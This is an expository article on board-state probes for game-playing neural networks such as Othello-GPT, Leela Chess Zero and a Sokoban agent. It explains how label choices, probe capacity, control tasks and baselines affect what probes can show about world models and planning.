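# Imperfect board-state probes and what they can show about planning in game-playing models

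## What a board-state probe is and how planning claims rest on it

A board-state probe is a small classifier that takes the internal activations of a game-playing neural network and outputs the content of each square on the board. Researchers use these probes to test whether a network tracks the position. Some also argue that the network plans, meaning roughly that it works out where future moves lead before it outputs the present one. Most of the evidence comes from Othello, chess and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets.

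The network turns its input into activations, the probe decodes a board from them, and a researcher uses that board, together with other evidence, to make a claim about planning. Errors can enter at each step.

### From a list of moves to activations

The best-studied network is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It is a transformer, like the networks behind present-day chatbots, but far smaller, with 8 layers and 25.3 million parameters according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). It is trained only to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. Each move is one of 60 tokens, one for every square on which a player can place a disc. The four centre squares have no token because they hold discs from the start. The model never receives a board or the rules, but after training on 20 million games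 of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. In Othello-GPT the important ones form a vector of 512 numbers at each move in the list, and every layer updates that vector. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update as a sum, which in words is:

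new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier moves. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, transforms what the vector already holds. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector after layer 5 equals the starting vector for the latest move plus everything layers 1 to 5 added. The vector at move 20 can depend only on moves 1 to 20. Othello-GPT accepts at most 59 moves, so its 8 layers produce up to 8 × 59 = 472 such vectors per game, and a probe typically takes one of them at a time.

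### Why the board must be computed

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of one or more enemy discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move misses a turn, so counting moves is not always enough to work out even the colour of the next disc.

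A two-move game shows the difficulty. In the notation of Li and colleagues, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black begins with discs on D4 and E5, White with discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which encloses D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White replies at C6, which encloses D5 on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. If White had replied at C4 instead, D4 would have flipped and D5 would have stayed black. Neither game includes a move at D5, and no token exists for that square. Its colour can be worked out only from the starting position, the flipping rule and both moves together.

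*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that in chess the move history shows fairly directly where a black knight stands, whereas an Othello disc can flip colour many moves after it is played. Part of the Othello board is also easy to infer, because any square outside the centre is occupied if its token has appeared in the move history. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses this to separate what can be predicted about the board without computing any flips from what the flips add. A probe that only distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones gives little evidence about whether the model tracks the game.

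### How a probe works

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines a probe as an auxiliary model that researchers train after the main model is finished and frozen. Freezing keeps the game model from adapting to the probe.

To train one, researchers run many games through the model and store the vector x at each move. An ordinary program that follows the rules works out the true board, which supplies the labels. For a single square, the simplest probe is

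p = softmax(Wx)

where W is a grid of learned weights. With 512 numbers in x and three possible labels (black, white, empty), W holds 1,536 weights, and Wx gives three scores. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. The label with the highest probability is the probe's reading, and the readings for all squares make up the decoded board.

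This is a linear probe, since each score is a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, so it can do more computing of its own. Li and colleagues' linear probes misread more than a fifth of squares when the labels were black, white and empty, while their best nonlinear probe misread fewer than 2 percent. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that linear probes succeed when the squares are labeled mine, yours or empty from the perspective of the player to move.

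Researchers must also choose which token's vector the probe reads. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trains linear probes on chess models whose moves span two or three tokens. It uses the vector at the last token of each move, which a separate program finds, because the move is complete only at that point. If the probe had read the vector one token earlier, its mistakes would have come from the experimenters' choice of token.

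A probe should be scored on games that were not in its training set. Li and colleagues randomly split their pairs of activation and label 8:2, so neighbouring positions from one game could appear in both the training and test sets. Consecutive positions share most of their discs, so this is an easier test than holding out whole games. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used the stricter kind of split for Sokoban, fitting the probes on 3,000 episodes from training levels and testing them on 1,000 episodes from separate validation levels.

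Researchers score probes in two ways. Per-square accuracy is the share of squares a probe classifies correctly. Whole-board accuracy is the share of positions in which it classifies every square correctly, which is a much harder standard.

### Models that receive moves and models that receive the board

Othello-GPT receives only moves, as does Chess-GPT, the model trained on game transcripts in Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). These models are never shown the board, but the moves determine it exactly. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million chess games, relies on this so that a program can check any answer. If a probe recovers the board from one of these models, the model or the probe must have computed it from the moves.

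*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a different kind of system, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The policy network proposes moves, and the paper studies it without the engine's external search. The network takes the current position as twelve 8×8 grids, one for each piece type of each colour, along with castling rights and similar details, and keeps a separate residual stream for each of the 64 squares. The Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues likewise receives the full puzzle at every step, as an 8×8×7 array.

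Decoding the current board from these networks proves very little. The networks receive the board as input, so a successful probe may only be recovering that input. Jenner and colleagues call board tracking "orthogonal to our work" for this reason. The informative targets are facts about the future that are not given in the input. In Leela, the target was the best move two turns ahead (the player's own next move after the opponent's reply). In Sokoban, it was, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next step onto it or push a box off it.

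Board input removes the error that comes from inferring the current position, but the correct label for a plan is less certain than the correct label for a square. Jenner and colleagues took their labels from the principal variation, the best line for both sides, that accompanies each chess puzzle. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved, because a network that fails a puzzle may be following some other, unknown line. Bush and colleagues based their labels on what the agent went on to do, so they could assign them only after an episode had ended. A probe can therefore read the network correctly and still disagree with its label, if the network had represented a plan that it later dropped.

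### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim is that the state is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. High accuracy on unseen games supports this claim, together with some check that the probe did not compute the state itself. Li and colleagues, for instance, ran the same probes on a network with random weights. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the state is absent than high accuracy is that it is present. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy among the misuses of probing. In the Othello work, linear probes for black and white failed because of the choice of labels, even though the network encoded the board.

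A stronger claim is that the model uses the decoded board state to produce its output. A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues give the example of leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access. *Playing Dumb* (2026), which examines how a chess transformer imitates players of different skill, also distinguishes whether a concept can be decoded from whether it affects the choice of move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises a specific version of the claim that many Othello researchers hold, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then derives the legal moves from that representation.

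Testing whether the model uses the board state that a probe decodes requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe reported a board with one square changed, and the model's predictions mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board. Beckmann and Queloz retell Kenneth Li's analogy of a crow that overhears Othello games and starts calling out legal moves. Decoding is like finding a grid of seeds on the crow's perch that matches the board, and intervention is like rearranging the seeds and hearing the crow's calls change. If an intervention doesn't change the predictions, the result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

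The strongest of the three claims is that the model looks ahead, meaning that it computes the consequences of possible future moves to choose its present one. Bush and colleagues say that planning requires an agent to form plans, which they define as sequences of potential future actions, to evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences, and to be influenced by them when it acts. A model can look ahead along a single line of play without comparing several. Jenner and colleagues call that comparison search, and they did not test for it.

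The main alternative explanation to look-ahead is that the network uses heuristics. A network can learn that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good, and play the move without representing what follows. A probe might still predict the follow-up capture, because the capture is obvious from the board. Evidence for look-ahead therefore also has to show that changing the network's representation of the future move changes its present choice, and that the effect depends on where the future move leads.

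The claim that a model chose a move because of what it leads to requires, among other things, that the model encodes the relevant position or future move and that this information affects its output. Confidence in look-ahead cannot reasonably exceed confidence in either condition. The first fails if the probe computed the future move from the position by itself, because the look-ahead then took place in the probe rather than in the model. Even if the model does encode the move, it may never use that information to decide what to play.

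The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, draws a related distinction between weak and strong senses of "world model". A model has a world model in the weak sense if the state is decodable, and in the strong sense if the representation is also coherent, causally used and able to support generalisation. The coherence requirement can be hard to meet. Cao and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and others on an Othello-GPT trained on championship games, which predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after another, although both openings lead to the same board.

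### One position from move list to claim

In the earlier game C5, C6, Black is to move and D5 is white. Othello-GPT processes two tokens, and a researcher stores the vector at the second one, say after layer 5, where Cao and colleagues take their readings. This vector can already contain a model error. For example, if the network tracked the first flip of D5 but not the second, the vector encodes D5 as black.

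The probe then multiplies the vector by its weights and outputs a state for each of the 64 squares. If it labels D5 black and every other square correctly, the mistake may be the model error just described, or it may be a probe error, in which the vector encodes white but the probe decodes it as black. The decoded board looks the same in both cases. A correct reading is also ambiguous, because a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the flips itself from traces of the two moves in the vector.

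One wrong square leaves a per-square accuracy of 63/64, or 98.4 percent, for this position, but it changes the legal moves more than that figure suggests. On the true board, Black can play C7, D6, E3 or F4. On the decoded board, Black can play B7, C7, E3, F3 or F4. The error removes D6, which was legal only because it captured D5, and adds B7 and F3, which are illegal on the true board.

To test whether the model uses D5, a researcher would edit the vector so that the probe's reading changes from white to black, then check whether the model's probability for D6 falls while those for B7 and F3 rise. This test can mislead because the edit may disturb other information in the same 512 numbers, or change the probe's reading without affecting whatever the model relies on.

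Suppose someone claims that the model prefers D6 because of the positions it leads to. Anyone checking this against the faulty board would dismiss a legal plan as impossible, and might accept a plan that begins with the illegal move F3. The claim is already implausible for the Othello-GPT trained on random games, because looking ahead does not help to predict moves picked at random from the legal ones. The direct evidence on planning comes instead from Leela and the Sokoban agents. In those cases the current board is known, but a probe may misread a move that has not been played yet.

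## How the labels and the shape of a probe decide what it finds

A probe can output only the labels its designers chose, and it can combine activations only in the ways its structure allows. Both limits affect its accuracy, so researchers can mistake a property of the probe for a property of the model. This happened with Othello-GPT, when two groups probed the same network and reached opposite conclusions about how it stores the board.

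### Two ways to label the same discs

Li and colleagues found that only their nonlinear probes could accurately classify squares as black, white or empty, so they concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

Nanda and colleagues used the same network but changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", so that a black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "theirs" when White is. With these relative labels, a linear probe misclassified only 0.4 percent of squares at its best layer. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe misclassified after each layer.

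| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Linear, black/white/empty (Nanda and colleagues) | Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Nanda and colleagues) | Linear, mine/theirs/empty (Nanda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 25.2 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 25.1 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
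| 4 | 20.6 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 25.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 25.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 23.1 | – | 4.6 | – | 0.5 |

The errors for Nanda and colleagues are 100 minus the accuracies they reported. Their notation places their first figure for the relative encoding, 90.9 percent accuracy, before layer 1, which is almost certainly one layer too early. Before layer 1 the vector holds only the latest move and its place in the game, and the same paper reports just 76.8 percent accuracy there on the easier question of whether a square is empty. The last column of the table therefore places the 90.9 percent figure after layer 1.

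The two groups' results differ by about one percentage point or less for nonlinear probes, but by three to five points for linear probes for colour. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 held-out games, while Li and colleagues used a random split of positions, which may explain part of the difference. Gaps of a few points between papers therefore mean little, but the drop from about 25 percent to 0.4 percent is much larger.

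### Why a weighted sum misses the colour

A little algebra explains the drop. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with black as +1 and white as −1, is then the product mt.

| Player to move (t) | Owner (m) | Colour (m × t) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | mine (+1) | black (+1) |
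| Black (+1) | theirs (−1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | mine (+1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | theirs (−1) | black (+1) |

Suppose the network's activations contain m and t, and a linear probe computes a score a·m + b·t + k, where a positive score means black. The scores in the two black rows, a + b + k and −a − b + k, must both be positive. They add up to 2k, so k must be positive. The scores in the two white rows, −a + b + k and a − b + k, must both be negative. They also add up to 2k, so k must be negative. No values of a, b and k can satisfy both conditions.

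Training makes the problem worse when m and t are balanced and independent, because all four rows are then equally common and neither m nor t correlates with colour. The weights that minimise the usual training loss are then zero, so the probe gives each colour a probability of one half.

This predicts an error rate close to what Li and colleagues measured. In their data, 52.95 percent of squares were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would misread half of the remaining 47.05 percent, or 23.5 percent of all squares. Their linear probes misread between 20.4 and 23.1 percent. They probably did better than random guessing because the player who has just moved has just gained discs. A disc is therefore somewhat more likely to belong to that player, so knowing whose turn it is gives a small clue to its colour.

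A nonlinear probe does not have this problem, because it can multiply. Its hidden layer uses a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) gives |z|, the size of z without its sign, and for values of +1 and −1

m × t = ½ (|m + t| − |m − t|)

Four hidden units are therefore enough to compute the colour of one square from m and t. The nonlinear probe could succeed whether the network stores colour in some complicated form or stores only m and t, with the probe doing the multiplication. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as they added hidden units, and took this to mean that bigger probes capture more of the network's knowledge. Accuracy would also rise if bigger probes did more of the computing themselves. Their comparison with an untrained network doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because an untrained network has no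 m for the probe to multiply.

The linear probes settle this, at least for colour. Because t × t is always 1, ownership (m) equals colour times turn (t). If the network had stored colour and turn but not ownership, a linear probe would have failed on mine and theirs as it did on black and white. It succeeded on mine and theirs, so a weighted sum can recover ownership but not colour.

Nanda and colleagues also found support for the relative encoding without using a probe. Each layer of Othello-GPT has eight attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves. Some heads draw only on moves by the player whose turn it is and others only on the opponent's, so each of these heads switches between Black's and White's moves from turn to turn. For empty squares, the researchers compared the probe with the network's weights by measuring the cosine similarity between the probe's "empty"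 direction and the direction first-layer heads use to write that someone has played on a square. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average over 60 squares was −0.862, as expected if the probe's "empty" largely means "not played".

More than one set of labels can work for the same network. Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect whether the latest move had flipped a given disc. These reached an F1 score of 97.1 percent, where F1 combines the share of reported flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe reports. The network had not been trained on flip labels, and a researcher who had tried only this label might have described the network as tracking changes to the board instead of the board itself.

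The same paper warns against "projecting our preconceptions" and gives the example of a hypothetical network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. A researcher probing for distance would call the representation nonlinear, while one probing for squared distance, which Newton's law uses, would call it linear. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends partly on the labels the researcher chooses.

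The labels can also be wrong. Nanda and colleagues describe labeling discs "mine" or "theirs" according to whether the move number is odd or even. After a player misses a turn, that rule swaps the two labels unless the experimenters correct for it, and a probe that reads ownership correctly would then be marked wrong on every disc.

### Measuring what the probe does by itself

Barez and colleagues distinguish between properties that are "computable from" a representation and properties that are "encoded in" it. The most common way to estimate how much a probe itself computes comes from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a network that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. They then trained the same probes on a control task with arbitrary labels.

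To build the control, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. Suppose "run" draws the tag for adjectives. In "they run" its true tag is a verb, and in "a long run" it is a noun, but its control tag is adjective in both. Nothing in English grammar helps with this task. The probe has to recognise the word from its vector and memorise the arbitrary tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

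selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A high value means the probe does well on the real labels and has little ability to learn arbitrary ones. These are their results for three probes on the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
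| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the large nonlinear probe could also memorise nearly every arbitrary tag, so its 97.3 percent is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2 percent. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 greatly reduced the probe's capacity to memorise and barely changed its accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

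Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of linear and nonlinear probes. The nonlinear probes often labelled a singular name such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural at the word "Systems". Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that these probes detect a proper noun and a plural ending separately and combine them themselves. If so, they combined grammatical features in the way a nonlinear probe can combine m and t in Othello.

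Selectivity can also change conclusions about layers. The linear probe scored slightly higher on grammar with ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than with its second (96.6 percent), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut.

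Applying the method to board games requires deciding what the control should measure. One could draw a random label for each square for each of the 60 possible latest moves, which would test whether a probe can memorise. But the difficulty in Othello-GPT was multiplication, so a more relevant control would have the probe predict the product of two facts that a linear probe can already read and that the network has no reason to combine, such as the owners of two distant discs. A probe that did well on this could also compute colour from m and t.

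### What control tasks leave open

Restricting a probe can hide information that is present. In a second experiment, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which other word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. Even with every probe tuned for selectivity, the best nonlinear probe scored 92.8 percent and the simpler one 91.0 percent. They concluded that the simpler kind could not reach some of the information about sentence structure. The linear colour probe for Othello-GPT has the same weakness more severely. It does hardly any computation of its own, and it missed a colour that the activations determine almost completely.

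The control score also depends on the model being probed. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, repeated the part-of-speech control on the language model GPT-2 and then on a copy with random weights. Control accuracy fell from 48.8 to 35.8 percent for the linear probe and from 69.6 to 45.7 percent for the nonlinear probe. It should have stayed the same if it measured only the probe's ability.

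Another probe in the comparison uses a learned prefix to steer GPT-2 into giving the label itself. It had the worst selectivity of the three probes, at 19.8 against 40.8 for the linear probe. But when GPT-2's weights were random, it scored only 13.1 percent on the real task, barely above the 12.6 percent from always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.8 percent. By this measure, the prefix learned the least by itself, so it ranked best of the three despite its low selectivity.

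Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject limiting a probe's complexity. They hold that probing should estimate mutual information, which is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the activations minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Any imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so a more accurate probe gives a better estimate, however complex it is. They call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

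Colour in Othello is a good test of this argument. When m and t are balanced and independent, neither alone gives any information about colour, but together they give exactly one bit, which is enough to tell black from white. A nonlinear probe recovers the whole bit and so correctly shows that the information is present, while a linear probe recovers none of it.

For claims about planning, whether a network's activations contain information about the board is usually the wrong question. The moves determine the board, so the activations cannot hold more information about it than the moves do. If the activations preserved the list of moves in any form, a powerful enough probe could replay the game and report every square, even if the network had computed nothing. Pimentel and colleagues prove the equivalent result for language, that a network's vectors hold no more information about grammar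 than the original sentence. They say researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

Voita and Titov propose a probing method in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). According to Barez and colleagues, it scores a probe on accuracy and complexity together, and treats a property as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it. Voita and Titov say the method does not need the tuning that selectivity requires.

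Even a linear probe with high selectivity may read information that the network never uses. A complexity score also depends on the labels. Ownership is simple to extract from Othello-GPT and colour is not, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. Barez and colleagues advise preferring simple probes and being cautious when a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds. In that situation, the Othello case suggests looking for two facts that a linear probe can read and whose product is the label.

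### Structure shared between squares

Relative labels let a linear probe read the board, but they don't show how the network arranges that information. A linear board probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Nothing in the probe connects "D3 is mine" with "D4 is mine" or with "D3 is empty". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) introduces a probe whose directions have to share parts.

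Their probe learns one list of numbers r for each square and one list f for each label. It converts the network's 512 activations into a small grid B, and computes the score for a given label on a given square as

score = r · B · f

The probe gives each label, such as "mine," a vector f of two numbers that it uses for all 64 squares. It gives each square, such as D3, a vector r of 52 numbers that it uses for all three labels. It classified 99 percent of squares correctly from layer 7 with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe.

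Lee and colleagues tested whether the linear probe just had more weights than it needed, in which case any compression might have worked. They compressed it with a standard method that assumes nothing about squares or labels. With the same number of weights as the new probe, the compressed probe reached only 85 percent, and it needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99 percent. Multiplying out the parts of the new probe also gave directions very similar to those of the separately trained linear probe. This match would mean little with 64 numbers per square, because the new probe could then store the linear one in a rearranged form, but it cannot do so with fewer.

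The lists for the squares formed a rough map of the board. About 60 percent of nearest neighbours among the lists belonged to squares that were also neighbours on the board. Such a map might come from the network, the design of the probe or Othello positions themselves, in which nearby discs tend to be related. To separate these possibilities, Lee and colleagues trained two comparison probes, one on Othello positions encoded with random vectors, without a network, and the other on boards where every square's content was chosen at random. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounted for 54 percent of the variation in the similarity of their lists for Othello-GPT, 24 percent for the randomly encoded positions and 3 percent for the random boards.

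All three probes read about 99 percent of squares correctly on their own data, so accuracy alone could not have distinguished them. The 24 percent shows that the probe and the statistics of the game can produce part of the map without any network, so only the excess over that figure in Othello-GPT is evidence about the model. But a probe that splits squares further into rows and columns also achieved near-perfect accuracy, so the data do not single out one way of dividing up the board. Lee and colleagues state that they do not claim the network itself uses this form.

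### One network, several sets of rules

Another way to separate the probe from the model is to keep the board and change the game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (*MetaOthello*, 2026) trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on ordinary Othello mixed with one variant, and fitted a separate linear probe for each game. In the NoMidFlip variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. In DelFlank, enclosed discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own colour. Iago has the same rules as ordinary Othello but scrambles which token represents each square.

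The researchers compared each direction in the Othello probe with its counterpart in the variant's probe, first directly and then after applying the single rotation that best aligned the two sets.

| Probes compared | Raw cosine similarity | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Othello and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | at most about 0.05 higher |
| Othello and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
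| Othello and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Randomly shuffled probes | about 0.03 | about 0.68 |

The last row matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to make even meaningless probes look fairly similar. A rotated similarity of 0.68 is therefore at chance level, while a raw similarity of 0.67 is far above it.

The 0.95 similarity for NoMidFlip suggests that the network uses nearly the same directions for that game and Othello. But part of the similarity may come from the labels. The two games agree whenever a move encloses only one or two discs in a line, so their probes trained on largely similar labels. Similar rules and labels are not enough to produce a high value, since Iago has both and its raw similarity to Othello was no better than chance.

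The 0.98 similarity for Iago after rotation compares only the probes, so Chawla and colleagues also tested the network itself. They learned one rotation from pairs of Othello and Iago activations, applied it to the activations from new Othello games, and let the network finish its computation. The network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly when they applied the rotation at any layer but the last. On their scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is a uniform guess, the score without the rotation was −2.9. The two games therefore share structure in the activations, not only in the fitted probes. In the other mixed networks, edits along the Othello probe's directions changed moves in the variant nearly as well as edits with the variant's own probe. This was true even for DelFlank, where the cosine was 0.67, so the cosine can understate how much two games share.

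The differences between the Othello and NoMidFlip probes were small, and were largest on the squares where the two games most often disagree. The chance of disagreement explained 35 percent of the variation in these differences at layer 5, 73 percent at layer 6 and 95 percent at layer 8. The probes' training could explain why the differences were largest on those squares, because the labels also differ most there. But the labels are the same at every layer, so the increase from layer 5 to layer 8 must come from a change in the network.

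The DelFlank probe worked well on ordinary games but was unreliable on some long move sequences that are legal in both Othello and DelFlank but almost never occur in random DelFlank games. On these sequences, the DelFlank probe at layer 5 classified about 67 percent of squares correctly, while the Othello probe classified about 99 percent of squares on its own board correctly from the same activations. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network settles on Othello early and that its representation of the DelFlank board then degrades. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the same probe's accuracy from 67.1 to 77.4 percent, so at least part of the loss came from the network. The cause of the rest is less clear because they used only linear probes, which would also fail if the network still represented the DelFlank board in a form that requires multiplication to decode.

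## How much of a probe's score the moves already explain

A probe that reads 75 percent of Othello squares correctly may do no better than a simple program that ignores flips. On average, almost half of the squares are empty, the list of moves shows which ones, and many discs still have the colour of the player who placed them. To interpret a probe's score, researchers have to compare it with what simpler methods achieve on the same positions.

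### Constant guesses and untrained networks

The simplest comparison is a rule that always answers "empty". Li and colleagues report 52.95 percent for this rule in their main text, apparently as an error rate, but a footnote puts the error rate at 47 percent. The rule is wrong about 53 percent of the time, because each move in Othello adds one disc to the initial four, so over moves 1 to 59 an average of 34 of the board's 64 squares are occupied.

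A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc at random should therefore have an error of about 26.5 percent, half of the 52.95 percent of squares that are occupied. The lower figure of 23.5 percent comes from mistaking 52.95 percent for the share of empty squares.

Nanda and colleagues used a slightly better guess, which was the most common content of each square at each move number across 60,000 games. It was right 61.8 percent of the time. A probe that does no better may have learned only what a typical game looks like at each stage.

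Li and colleagues also trained their probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. These are the percentages of squares the probes misclassified after layer 7.

| Probe (black/white/empty) | Random weights | Trained Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7 | 22.2 |
| Nonlinear | 26.2 | 1.7 |

Training the network cut the nonlinear probe's error by 24.5 percentage points and the linear probe's by only 6.5. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) describes the linear probes as "close to random", which is fair if "random" means a network with random weights. Both linear probes, however, did far better than a constant guess.

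Probes can do well on an untrained network because random weights scramble the information about the moves but don't remove it. The nonlinear probe's error of 26.2 percent is close to the 26.5 percent expected from recognising every empty square and guessing the colours of the pieces. The probe may not work exactly this way, but the match suggests it recovered little beyond which squares were occupied.

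*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison for interpretability research in general. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. In the paper's demonstration, a probe on a language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Comparing the probe only with chance would have made this look like a discovery about the model. The paper also suggests comparing against networks with only some layers reset or partly trained networks, which can help show where in the network or when in training the information appears.

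The random-weights baseline also needs checking. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only 34 to 37 percent for theirs, while the error rates in Li and colleagues' paper correspond to 71 to 75 percent. The lower range is close to random guessing among three labels and worse than always answering "empty". Nanda and colleagues' baseline probe probably failed to train properly, so the gap of about 65 points between it and the best mine/theirs probe overstates what training added to the network.

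If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on a random one, the architecture and the probe don't account for the whole score, but this doesn't show that the trained network computes flips. Training might only have taught it to keep a record of who placed each disc, which a probe could read more easily than the random network's scrambled encoding of the moves.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

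In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg tests this possibility by leaving the network out of the comparison. The method has four steps.

1. Choose the target, the full input and a restricted set of simple inputs before looking at the probe's score. In Othello, the target is the content of a square and the full input is the list of moves.
2. Train ordinary classifiers to predict the target from the simple inputs alone. The best one's accuracy on unseen games is the floor.
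3. Find the best score possible from the full input, which is the ceiling. In Othello it is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.
4. Subtract the floor from the ceiling to get the headroom, and calculate how much of it the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and a U of 1 means it recovers everything the full input determines. U is negative when the probe scores below the floor. Garg calls this a floor because only a score above it can count as evidence of anything beyond the simple inputs.

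For targets that are numbers instead of categories, Garg replaces accuracy with R², the share of the target's variance that a prediction explains. The floor is then

1 − (average variance of the target once the simple inputs are known) / (total variance of the target)

and the ceiling is the same expression with the full input.

These definitions refer to the best possible predictor. In practice the floor comes from trained classifiers, and a weak classifier makes the floor too low and U too high. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a language model has already seen a benchmark's questions. To address this problem, it requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. It also requires a control task with random labels, because a floor doesn't measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

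### The Othello board without flips

Garg built three sets of simple inputs for Othello, each containing the one before.

- **Position:** the move number and the location of the square.
- **Recency:** also whether either player used the square in the last four moves, which player it was, and how far the square is from the latest move.
- **Placement:** also whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did, and how many moves ago.

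The placement set describes the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped. In the two-move game C5, C6, this no-flip board is correct because D5 turned black and then white again. If White replies at C4 instead, D4 and D5 each flip once, so the no-flip board is wrong on two of the 64 squares. Errors build up as more discs flip, but the classifiers can partly compensate by learning how often discs of a given age and location have changed colour.

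To compare these inputs with Othello-GPT, Garg generated 1,000 random games, took eight positions from each, and used each game for either training or testing, never both. On the test games, the nonlinear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.892 and the linear one scored 0.745. The linear probe for mine, theirs and empty scored 0.986. The table compares these scores with each floor.

| Simple inputs | Floor, black/white | U, linear black/white | U, nonlinear black/white | Floor, mine/theirs | U, linear mine/theirs |
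|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Recency | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Placement | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The position floor of 0.62 nearly matches the 61.8 percent that Nanda and colleagues got by guessing each square's most common content. Adding recency makes little difference, but adding placement raises the floor to 0.80.

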